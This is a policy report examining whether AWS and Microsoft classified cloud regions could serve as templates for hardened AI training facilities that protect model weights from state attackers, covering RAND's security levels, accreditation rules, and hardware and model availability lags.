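# Classified Government Cloud Regions as Templates for Hardened AI Training Compute

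## What classified cloud regions are and why they are proposed for AI training

A classified cloud region is a group of nearby data centers that a commercial cloud company operates without any connection to the internet, and that the US government has accredited to hold Secret or Top Secret data. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft run such regions for military and intelligence customers. The service works mostly like ordinary cloud computing, in that the company owns the machines and customers rent processing power and storage. It differs in who may enter the buildings, who may log in, and how data gets in or out.

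AI developers now hold files that foreign intelligence services have good reason to want, and they keep them in data centers designed for speed and cost. Classified regions have drawn interest as a model for AI training because the US government has spent years paying cloud companies to protect its own secrets against the same services. Whether developers could use that work, and whether several could do so at once, depends on what the regions protect and against whom.

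### Classified data and the air gap

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification for US government information, based on the harm that officials can reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: Confidential for damage to national security, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage." Intelligence agencies further restrict their most closely held material, which they call Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI). People may work on SCI only in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose.

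The order lets officials classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for the government. A model that a private company trains with its own money would normally not qualify. A developer that moved into a classified region would therefore get the protection of the facility, but its files would not become classified by being there.

The most distinctive technical feature of such a region is the air gap, which means that its systems have no network connection to the outside. Data crosses an air gap only through controlled transfer points or on physical media. The air gap removes an attacker's easiest route, breaking in remotely, but other routes remain. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal an AI model, including gaining digital access to air-gapped networks, bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, and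 reading the electromagnetic signals that computers give off.

### Why model weights are worth stealing

To train a frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability), a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a program on thousands of specialized chips called accelerators. For weeks or months, the program repeatedly makes a prediction, measures the error, and slightly adjusts a very large set of numbers called the model weights. The weights hold nearly everything the training run produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

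Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run them and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. Besides the commercial loss, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that a thief could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests and distribute the altered version.

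AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) calls copying the weight files trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. The files run to terabytes, however, and RAND sees their size as some advantage to the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than one of a few pages. Training also suits isolation better than most uses of a model. A chatbot must answer customers over the internet, whereas a training run can, in principle, take in its data at the start and release one set of weights at the end. Isolation protects the weights only while they stay inside. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that an attacker cannot extract the weights.

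Like model weights, the techniques that make training efficient are worth stealing, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND work to cover them. It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A researcher can reveal such a technique in a short conversation, which a hardened data center does little to prevent, so the case for building one rests mainly on protecting the weights.

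### Five levels of security, defined by the attacker

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which are now the common vocabulary for this subject. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system can withstand. The accompanying lists of locks, software and procedures are benchmarks, or expert estimates of the minimum each level would require. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the underlying scale of attackers, with the people, time and money behind a single operation.

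| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals taking easy opportunities | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access |
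| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The definition of SL5 is more tentative than those of the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, or most of that attacker's operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the operations in its class. Defenders should also expect fewer SL5-type attacks than SL4-type ones, since RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of the SL5 type.

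The case for classified facilities comes from the SL5 benchmark, which calls for weight storage on a completely isolated network, strict limits on hardware and software suppliers, eight independent layers of security, and protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret/SCI material. The last requirement is only one of many, so a facility could meet it and still fall short of SL5. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn the benchmark into data center requirements, is much more detailed.

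The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights, and some insisted on a number in the low tens. In response to the worry that SL5 would lock down a whole company, Nevo argues that most work at an AI lab does not require direct read access to the full weights, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

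The *Financial Times* reported in early December 2026 that security reviews had placed two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) appears to describe the same assessments but puts both companies below SL3. The rating deserves some caution because it comes from two unnamed people and the reviews are not public. If it is roughly right, both companies are far from SL5. On RAND's scale, the operations SL5 is meant to stop have a hundred times the people and a thousand times the budget of the criminal gangs SL3 is meant to stop.

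No theft of a frontier developer's weights has come to light in that time. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented case as of December 2025. The nearest later incident was a test in which researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

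The lack of a known theft is less reassuring than it sounds, because a thief can take a copy and leave the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and such intruders often go unnoticed for years.

### The case for sharing the cost

Much of the cost of stopping a state attacker does not depend on how much computing there is to protect. A team that hunts for unknown software flaws has to examine the same code whether it runs on one thousand accelerators or one hundred thousand. Verifying a chip design and hiring people who have defended against intelligence agencies are also largely fixed costs. Spending on guards, machine inspections, shielding, and the premium for equipment from trusted suppliers grows with the size of the facility.

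Sharing a facility reduces only the fixed part of each developer's security overhead. Let *F* be the fixed yearly cost of security, *C* a developer's yearly spending on computing, and *v* the additional security cost per dollar of computing. A developer working alone pays *F/C + v* in security costs per dollar of computing. If *k* developers of equal size share one facility, each pays *F/(kC) + v*. If *F* were $500 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the fixed part would add 5 percent to the bill of a developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing and 100 percent to the bill of one that spends $500 million. If five developers of the smaller size shared a facility, the fixed part would add 20 percent to each one's bill.

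The attacker also has economies of scale. RAND notes that states build up tools and access over years and reuse them, so each additional operation costs them far less than one built from scratch. A small developer with a valuable model may face the same adversary as a large one, with a fraction of the revenue to spend on defense.

Sharing does not reduce *v*, and it adds security risks. Rivals in one building need protection from one another, and a facility that holds five companies' weights is a better target than one that holds a single company's. The case for sharing is also weaker for the largest developers, who can spread the fixed cost over their own spending. Competition is more likely to be the obstacle for them. In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind rivals that do not.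 He adds that companies bear only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits would not suffer. A shared facility could ease the competitive problem if the leading companies all joined and paid, but they would still bear only part of the harm from a breach.

Existing classified regions make the argument more attractive because the government and its suppliers have already paid part of *F* by putting up buildings, vetting staff and working out procedures. AWS also plans a large expansion of its government regions. How much of this work a developer could reuse depends on how closely the threats to government data match the threats to model weights, and on whether the regions have capacity for training.

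### Who has proposed government help

The White House took up part of the idea in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In its section on high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, the plan recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead that work, with industry taking part. The plan also recommends that agencies make more use of classified computing environments for AI work. It calls for resistance to "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's description of SL5.

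These provisions cover the places where agencies deploy AI models on sensitive data and do not offer developers a place to train. A separate item recommends that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and others work with leading developers on protection against hackers and insiders, but it mentions no facilities. Another recommends that the Pentagon secure priority access to cloud computing in a national emergency, which could interrupt the work of developers renting from the same cloud companies. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan is not formally binding and only recommends actions for agencies to consider.

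Nevo's essay for IFP goes considerably further, proposing a national sprint of two to three years, under the National Security Council and the White House science office, to develop what SL5 would require in hardware, software, personnel and facilities. He wants the option of SL5 to be ready before anyone needs it, because he says the country would otherwise still be years away from it when the need arose.

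He sets out three steps for facilities. Federal agencies would first study feasibility, including whether existing government and commercial sites could be refitted. The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would then back small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch. Full-scale SL5 data centers would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, much as contractors run the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

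Nevo also states that no existing facility or security plan allows full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states. If he is right, today's classified regions are at best a starting point. He includes existing sites in the feasibility study, which suggests he thinks they may be worth adapting. *America's AI Action Plan*, by contrast, treats classified computing as something for agencies to adopt now, for their own purposes.

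### Three ways to use the model

Developers could rent space in the existing regions alongside government agencies, in buildings that already have guards, cleared staff and accreditation. If this option is available at all, it is the quickest and requires the least new construction. But the cloud companies built these regions for government work, so developers would need both permission to use them and enough accelerators in one place for training.

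A cloud company or the government could instead build a new region for AI developers. It would follow the same security rules and still need official approval, but its designers could plan from the start for large training runs and for tenants who compete with one another. Nevo's full-scale data centers are a government-owned version of this. A company could also own such a region, if some agency had a reason to sponsor a facility used mainly by private companies.

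The remaining option is for developers to build private facilities to the same standards, alone or as a group, without government accreditation. They could copy the air gap, the physical construction and the access rules, and begin without any agency's approval. It would be harder to replicate the government's help, which Nevo lists as including intelligence about specific threats, background screening beyond what employers can ordinarily do, and test attacks by the National Security Agency and the CIA. A private builder would have to persuade the government to provide this help, or accept a weaker defense against the attackers whose threat justifies the expense.

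## The secret and top secret regions AWS and Microsoft run

AWS runs four classified regions, two for Secret data and two for Top Secret. Microsoft runs two classified clouds, Azure Government Secret and Azure Government Top Secret, and each spans more than one region. Both companies also sell government clouds, AWS GovCloud and Azure Government, for sensitive but unclassified work. These are easy to confuse with the classified regions, and they often get new chips and models before the classified regions do.

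AWS opened GovCloud in 2011 and its first classified region, Top Secret-East, in 2014 under a CIA contract. FedScoop's *Amazon launches second region dedicated to 'Top Secret' government work* places Top Secret-East in Northern Virginia, and AWS describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. A Secret region followed in 2017. AWS announced Top Secret-West in 2021, according to its *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* (2025). It opened its newest region, Secret-West, on October 22, 2025 (AWS, 2025).

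| Region or cloud | Level | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Top Secret-East | Top Secret | 2014 |
| AWS Secret, now Secret-East | Secret | 2017 |
| Azure Government Secret | Secret | Before Azure Government Top Secret |
| Azure Government Top Secret | Top Secret | August 2021 |
| AWS Top Secret-West | Top Secret | 2021 |
| AWS Secret-West | Secret | October 2025 |

AWS built the second region at each level mainly so that customers could keep operating if they lost the first. The two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart. When AWS announced Secret-West in June 2025, the Army's chief information officer said it would serve as a backup site for combat systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers*. Each AWS region contains several availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power and networking. That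 layout suits a military database better than a training run, which works best with all its accelerators close together on one fast network. Even if the regions held many accelerators in total, a developer could train efficiently only on those in one place.

When Microsoft first announced its Top Secret regions, it said that the buildings were complete and that it was still working with the government on accreditation. It later opened the regions with more than 60 services, after officials had approved the computer systems and the buildings under two intelligence community directives, ICD 503 and ICD 705. Customers had fewer services to choose from at higher classification levels. Azure Government Secret had 73 services by the time the Top Secret regions opened, and the unclassified Azure Government already had 137 approved for the most sensitive data it handles when those regions were first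 announced.

### What is separate and what is shared

Azure's government clouds have their own data centers, their own staff of US citizens, and network fiber separate from the commercial service, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Azure Government Top Secret* (2021). *Technical Comparison & Benefits*, from the software reseller Carahsoft, adds that all Azure Government Secret regions are in the continental United States and that only screened and cleared US personnel operate them. AWS's *Security on a global scale* describes a comparable group, the Amazon Dedicated Cloud team, which builds and installs tools on air-gapped networks for the intelligence agencies.

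The control software has to be separate as well. Every cloud region depends on programs that start and stop machines, check who is logging in, and record what each customer uses. An ordinary region can use copies of these programs running elsewhere, but a region behind an air gap needs a full set of its own and people on the inside to maintain it. This is one reason such a region costs more to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

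The air gap separates these regions from the internet, but thousands of government users still reach them from their own offices over networks of the same classification. Microsoft describes Azure Government Top Secret as "natively connected to classified networks", and customers can order private high-capacity links to it. AWS offers similar dedicated links to its Secret regions, for customers that include intelligence agencies, the military, civilian agencies and defense contractors.

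These links would be a drawback for an AI developer. Someone who worked at an agency, or who had broken into its classified network, could reach the region, and only the barriers between customers would protect the developer's weights. That falls short of the complete isolation in RAND's SL5 benchmark. A new region built for AI developers could leave out the links to the agencies, because its tenants would not need them.

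AWS and Microsoft use largely the same designs for their classified and commercial regions. Microsoft built its Top Secret regions to offer the same capabilities as commercial Azure, and both companies equip their classified regions with the same types of machine they rent to ordinary customers. The main benefit is that customers can write and test software on cheap, unclassified systems and then move the finished code to the classified ones, a practice Microsoft calls "build low and deploy high". An AI developer that already trains on AWS or Azure could probably bring much of its training code across without rewriting it.

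Using the same designs in commercial and classified regions also has a security drawback. A flaw in a shared program or chip is present in both, and an attacker can study the commercial version at leisure by opening an account. The attacker would still need a way into a classified region to exploit the flaw there.

### How software crosses the gap

For a long time, developers using the systems of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, copied their software onto CDs on the unclassified side and walked them over to the classified side. Mohseni (2025), in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*, reports that the agency has since gained approval for a faster method, a cross-domain solution made by AWS. A cross-domain solution is a controlled transfer point between two networks of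 different classification. It checks each file against a set of rules and passes on only what the rules allow.

The difference is large for AI, since a CD holds about 700 megabytes and a model with one terabyte of weights would fill more than 1,400 CDs. AWS and Microsoft presumably use large drives or an approved transfer system for their own models and updates, but their launch announcements do not explain the process. The delay before new products appear in the classified regions is the best public evidence of how well the process works.

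### Chips arrive more than a year late

AWS began renting out machines with Nvidia's H100, then the leading accelerator for training, on July 26, 2023 (AWS, 2023). It added them to its Secret cloud nearly 13 months later, on August 15, 2024 (AWS, 2024). Microsoft launched machines with the H200, a later version of the H100 with more memory, for commercial customers on October 2, 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). It announced them for both of its classified clouds 14 months later (*Unlocking New Possibilities*, 2025).

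Two cases from two companies cannot establish a trend, but they give no sign that the delay is shrinking. The delay may be longer for Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. AWS was selling machines with the B200, a Blackwell chip, in Northern Virginia by July 23, 2025, according to its *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances are now available in US East (N. Virginia)* (2025). It brought them to the unclassified GovCloud on May 6, 2026, nine and a half months later (AWS, 2026). It does not appear to have announced them for its Secret or Top Secret regions. If they are still missing there in early December 2026, the delay has already passed 16 months. However, AWS asks customers to contact it for details of its classified services, so it could have installed the chips without announcing them.

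Some hardware in the classified regions is unsuitable for large training runs. In February 2025, AWS added machines with Nvidia L4 GPUs to its Secret cloud (AWS, 2025). An L4 has 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with 141 for an H200, and AWS recommends these machines for tasks such as translation, image analysis and graphics.

A developer renting in the existing regions would probably train on chips one generation older than its competitors' chips. It could compensate by using more of them for longer, but that would raise the cost and take up more of a limited supply. This matters less to agencies that only want to run a finished model, because an older chip can usually run a new model, though more slowly.

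### Models now arrive within weeks

Microsoft made GPT-4 available in Azure Government Top Secret in May 2024, about 14 months after OpenAI released it to the public. The work took about 18 months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Microsoft deploys air-gapped AI for classified defense, intelligence customers* (2024), so it must have begun before the public release. Microsoft was setting up a new service as well as moving a model, and it had not run GPT-4 in an isolated environment before.

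AWS followed on January 13, 2025, when it launched Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers, in its top secret cloud (AWS News, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AWS Top Secret*, 2025). The launch included an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out 12 weeks earlier. It did not include Bedrock's features for building agents and for connecting a model to a customer's own documents, which AWS promised for future releases.

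Bedrock reached the Secret-East region on November 22, 2025, with a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* lists the standard model with an identifier dated September 29, 2025, which implies a delay of about eight weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released on December 11, 2025, was in both of Microsoft's classified clouds within five weeks, by January 15, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026). Microsoft attributed the faster schedule to demand from government customers.

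| Product | Commercial release | Classified release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (AWS) | July 2023 | August 2024, Secret | Nearly 13 months |
| Nvidia H200 (Azure) | October 2024 | December 2025, Secret and Top Secret | 14 months |
| GPT-4 (Azure) | March 2023 | May 2024, Top Secret | About 14 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (AWS) | October 2024 | January 2025, Top Secret | 12 weeks |
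| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (AWS) | September 2025 | November 2025, Secret | About 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 (Azure) | December 2025 | January 2026, Secret and Top Secret | 5 weeks |

The most likely reason for the difference is that a model is software. Once a company has approval for the service that runs models, it can copy a new model across the air gap and install it on chips already in place. To add new chips, the company has to buy, ship, and inspect them, then install them in an accredited building with enough power and cooling.

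The figures for models probably make these regions look better than they are. They cover only the models that the companies chose to bring over, and they measure when a company offered a model, which may be well before anyone could use it. When Microsoft announced GPT-4 for Top Secret users, defense officials still had to approve it for their systems. DISA did not authorize Microsoft's OpenAI service at the Secret level until February 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft's Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025).

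The delay may also have stopped shrinking. GPT-5.2 appears to be the newest OpenAI model that Microsoft has announced for its classified clouds. Microsoft (2026) put the later GPT-5.6 on its commercial service on July 9, 2026, and the model took two months to reach even the unclassified Azure Government. *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) announced that step without mentioning Secret or Top Secret customers. Similarly, AWS (2026) added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to GovCloud, its unclassified government cloud, on September 1, 2026.

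Politics can matter as much as engineering in these regions. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks. The deals followed a contract dispute with Anthropic over ethical limits on the use of AI in warfare and surveillance (DefenseScoop, 2026). AWS had launched Bedrock at both the secret and top secret levels with Anthropic's models. OpenAI has agreed to sell its models for classified work through AWS as well as Microsoft, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI expands government footprint with AWS deal, report says*. A developer that trained its models in a region built for government customers would have to consider how a similar dispute could affect its access.

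### Running a model and training one

Nearly all public announcements about AI in these regions concern running a finished model, which takes far less hardware than training one. A model with 500 billion weights, each stored in one byte, occupies 500 gigabytes and fits on a single Azure machine, whose eight H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. Training it with a common method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the program also has to store the latest adjustments, running averages of past ones, and a more precise copy of the weights. That comes to 8,000 gigabytes, or eight machines, before counting memory for the training data being processed.

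Eight machines have enough memory to hold the model but would take far too long to train it, so a frontier run uses thousands of chips. The chips have to combine their adjustments at every step, and a slow connection leaves them idle while they wait.

The individual machines in the classified regions are good enough for training AI models. AWS offers H100 machines in its Secret cloud for training and running large language models, and each can exchange data with others at up to 3,200 gigabits per second. Microsoft's H200 machines have the same network speed and work with Azure Machine Learning, its service for building and training models.

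Neither company has disclosed how many of these GPUs it has installed in its classified clouds. When AWS launched its H100 machines commercially, it said it would install them in clusters of up to 20,000 chips. Its announcement for the Secret cloud a year later repeats much of the same text but gives no cluster size. Microsoft says its H200 machines "can scale up to thousands of GPUs", but this describes what the machine type allows, not what Microsoft has installed in either classified cloud. It also says it is expanding its capacity there but gives no figure.

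The services through which agencies use commercial models also keep training separate. Users of GPT-4 in Azure Government Top Secret could not train it on new information. This limit is better understood as a condition of the service, in which customers send questions to a fixed model. Nextgov/FCW attributes it to the air gap, but a model can still be trained on data already inside an isolated network. AWS similarly promises that Bedrock will not keep customers' material, use it to improve the underlying models, or share it with their developers.

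Agencies may well train or adapt smaller models on the same machines, and Amazon expects more of this. Amazon says its planned expansion of nearly 1.3 gigawatts across GovCloud and the classified regions would include tools for training and customizing models, along with Nvidia chips and its own Trainium accelerators. But neither AWS nor Microsoft appears to have announced a frontier training run in a classified region. Frontier models brought in from outside have run in these regions, but that is weaker evidence for the first option, renting space to train one there.

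In March 2026, Microsoft released confidential-computing machines for US government environments and filed the announcement under Azure Government Secret (Microsoft, 2026). These machines encrypt data in memory even while a program is using it, which could matter to tenants who distrust one another. Microsoft presents them partly as a protection against insiders.

### A cloud for nuclear weapons work

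The most recent addition to this group serves only the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA announced the cloud environment, which it set up with AWS, on June 30, 2026. It handles Secret/Restricted Data, the legal category for sensitive information about nuclear weapons and materials at the Secret level. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud environment authorized agency-wide for such data.

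The new environment gives the NNSA's laboratories, production plants and other sites around the country common tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis. It will also house the agency's first work under the Genesis Mission, a program the president launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI.

The project is a useful precedent for the second option, a new accredited region for AI developers. It shows that a commercial provider can adapt its classified cloud to users with unusual secrets and special rules for handling them. The parallel is limited because the NNSA is a government agency that protects government information and can approve the system for its own use. The agency also does not say how many accelerators the environment has, or whether AWS constructed new buildings for it or set aside part of an existing region. Setting aside part of an existing region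 would be much cheaper and would provide little evidence of how hard it is to build a new one.

Cleared defense contractors and certain research centers can now also rent space in Secret-East through a program called AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, according to Amazon (2026).

### Google, Oracle and the CoreWeave plan

Google and Oracle compete with AWS and Microsoft for classified cloud work, and both were among the eight companies in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's category for cloud services that hold Secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes as supporting highly restricted data. A company can sign an agreement to supply AI to a classified network without owning the data centers behind it. Reflection, a small AI developer, signed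 on the same terms as global cloud providers.

CoreWeave would be a different kind of entrant because its systems are designed for large training runs. It rents accelerators to the largest AI companies, including Meta and Anthropic. On July 30, 2026, it announced a plan with Leidos, a defense contractor, to run its cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs. CoreWeave would supply the computing platform, and Leidos would handle accreditation, security design and customization for each agency, as reported in The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026).

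The companies intend to sell intelligence and defense agencies a classified cloud for training and running models, along with simulation tools and links to military units in the field. They did not offer the facilities to private developers in their announcement. The plan would still combine a platform built for AI training with a SCIF-accredited building, the two things the second option requires.

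The arrangement was still only a plan when the companies announced it. CoreWeave said in a filing that it depended on definitive agreements the two had not yet signed, and that deployment would follow the government's needs and budget priorities. CoreWeave has a commercial reason to pursue the arrangement, since much of its $99.4 billion order backlog comes from a few very large customers.

In early 2026, CoreWeave had more than one gigawatt of computing in operation and contracts for over 3.5 gigawatts. The Next Web expects the classified part to be tiny by comparison, because CoreWeave can install classified machines only in buildings the government has accredited for them.

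## How a region is accredited to hold classified data

Before a classified region opens, government officials approve the cloud company, the building and the computer systems in it. Each customer then needs approval for its own use of those systems. DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, gives the main approval for data up to Secret. Intelligence agencies approve Top Secret regions under their own rules.

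A developer renting capacity in an existing region would benefit from approvals the provider already holds, while the builder of a new region would have to obtain its own. A private facility could follow the same requirements, but no official would be responsible for checking that it did.

### What each impact level allows

The Pentagon sorts cloud services by impact level (IL), which reflects how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss would cause. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines four levels. The numbering has gaps because DISA folded levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026).

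Two kinds of unclassified data get extra protection. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that agencies must safeguard by law or policy. National security systems are government systems that serve military and intelligence functions, and even their unclassified data belongs at IL5 or higher. As of January 2025, DISA's main requirements were:

| Level | Data allowed | Separation | Connection | Provider's staff |
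|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and other low-sensitivity data | Can share machines with any customer | Internet | No citizenship restriction |
| IL4 | CUI | Virtual separation is enough, even from nongovernment customers | Usually a private link to the Pentagon's unclassified network, through a monitored gateway | US citizens, nationals or permanent residents |
| IL5 | More sensitive CUI, and unclassified data from national security systems | Physical separation from nonfederal customers | Same as IL4, but the service must keep working if the Pentagon cuts its internet access | Same as IL4, with deeper background checks for staff who can reach customer data |
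| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret | Dedicated infrastructure, physically separate from nonfederal customers and from the provider's other systems | Private links to the Pentagon's Secret network | US citizens, normally with at least a Secret clearance |

Inside an IL6 region, two federal agencies may share physical machines, separated only by software. Nonfederal customers need physically separate infrastructure, and at IL6, unlike at lower levels, DISA counts the building space as part of that separation.

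A private AI developer would normally be a nonfederal customer. Contractors can use an IL6 region when they operate a Secret system for the Pentagon, but a company training its own commercial model would not be doing that. Under these rules, its training run could not share machines with agencies' Secret data and would probably need its own room. Renting in an existing region would then mean installing new hardware next to it, which would reduce this option's speed advantage.

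The Impact Level scale stops at Secret. It has no Impact Level 7, although the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with AI companies use that label. For data classified above Secret, DISA refers military customers to cloud services that the intelligence community has approved. Much of that data is intelligence, and the intelligence agencies set the rules for systems that hold it.

### How the requirements build on one another

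The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a catalog of security controls called SP 800-53. A control is a single safeguard, such as screening people before they get access or recording who logged in. Nobody applies the whole catalog to every system, so other bodies select from it.

FedRAMP, the program through which federal agencies reuse one another's reviews of cloud services, groups the controls into Low, Moderate and High baselines, and IL6 services start from High. Because FedRAMP does not cover classified information, the Committee on National Security Systems adds requirements in an instruction called CNSSI 1253. It rates each system by the harm that would follow if someone read the data, altered it, or made it unavailable. IL6 services must meet the high standard for protecting data from being read or altered, while customers settle availability in their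 contracts. CNSSI 1253 also includes additional controls for classified information.

DISA uses the name FedRAMP+ for the controls and stricter settings that the Pentagon adds to FedRAMP. For example, NIST's control requires staff to be screened before they get access, and FedRAMP leaves the customer to specify the type of investigation. For IL6, DISA requires at least the investigation needed for a Secret clearance. People whose work could affect the whole government must pass the deeper investigation used for Top Secret clearances, and a provider must have at least five employees who have passed it.

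Under the 2022 edition of DISA's guide, IL5 and IL6 differed mostly in their requirements for dedicated infrastructure, an approved building and cleared staff, which are also the most expensive things for a private builder to copy. Their security controls were nearly identical. Schellman's *DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements* counted 430 at each level for services on the High baseline, with IL6 dropping one control that IL5 had and adding another. The total has probably changed since.

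### Provisional authorization and authority to operate

Some part of the Pentagon has to sponsor a cloud service before its provider can apply for IL6. An independent assessor, usually hired by the provider, then tests the controls and writes a report. For a commercial site, DISA reviews the report jointly with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees how contractors protect classified information. Under DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024), a Pentagon working group also comments before staff draft the final documents. If DISA's authorizing official accepts the remaining risk, they sign a provisional authorization, which lets military customers rely on the service at that impact level.

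A provisional authorization covers one cloud service, not the whole company or its data centers. It does not approve any customer's system, so each customer also needs an authority to operate (ATO). For example, an Army office that rented machines in a Secret region would be responsible for securing its own operating systems, applications and data. The Army's authorizing official would read DISA's file on the region, weigh the risks of both the region and the office's system, and decide whether to accept them.

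An AI developer working for itself would have no such official. DISA's authorization would still cover the machines, the network and the software that divides them among customers. But nobody in government would have examined the training system the developer ran on top, and an attacker could steal the weights through a flaw in that system just as well as through one in the region itself.

A provider building a new Secret region also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's decision that a company may hold classified information at a site. To get one, it needs a contract that involves such information. DISA therefore considers it impossible to grant an IL6 authorization before a contract award, unless the provider already has the service in a cleared facility under another contract. A cloud company could build the facility at its own risk, but it would need a government customer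 before the region could open with accreditation. The second option, a new region for AI developers, thus depends on some agency having classified work to place there.

### How intelligence agencies approve systems

Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 governs the approval of computer systems that handle SCI, the most closely held intelligence. It also covers systems at any classification level that the intelligence agencies operate and mostly fund through the national intelligence budget. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) replaced the 2015 version with a broader directive, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*.

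Each agency head can appoint an authorizing official, normally the agency's chief information officer. A separate assessor examines the system but may not make the decision. The official can authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or refuse, and has to explain the choice. ODNI tells these officials to weigh security against the mission, the budget and the schedule, among other things, and to accept only as much risk as the mission requires. Two officials could therefore reach different decisions about the same weakness if one agency needs the system more than the other.

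For services that many intelligence agencies share, the intelligence community's chief information officer makes the accreditation decision or delegates it. Other agencies should accept an existing assessment without repeating the tests unless their own official sees a need, but they should test anything that differs in the new setting. Reusing assessments saves a great deal of work but also spreads mistakes. ODNI acknowledges that in a connected environment, when one agency accepts a risk, all of them effectively accept it.

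Authorizing officials must be government employees, so a private company could not obtain this approval by appointing its own official. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is intended to build on IL6, assigns facility accreditation to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. That person would have a conflict of interest because they would work for the executives who bear the cost of delays. The government partly avoids this conflict by not letting the provider make the decision.

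### Walls, alarms and leaking signals

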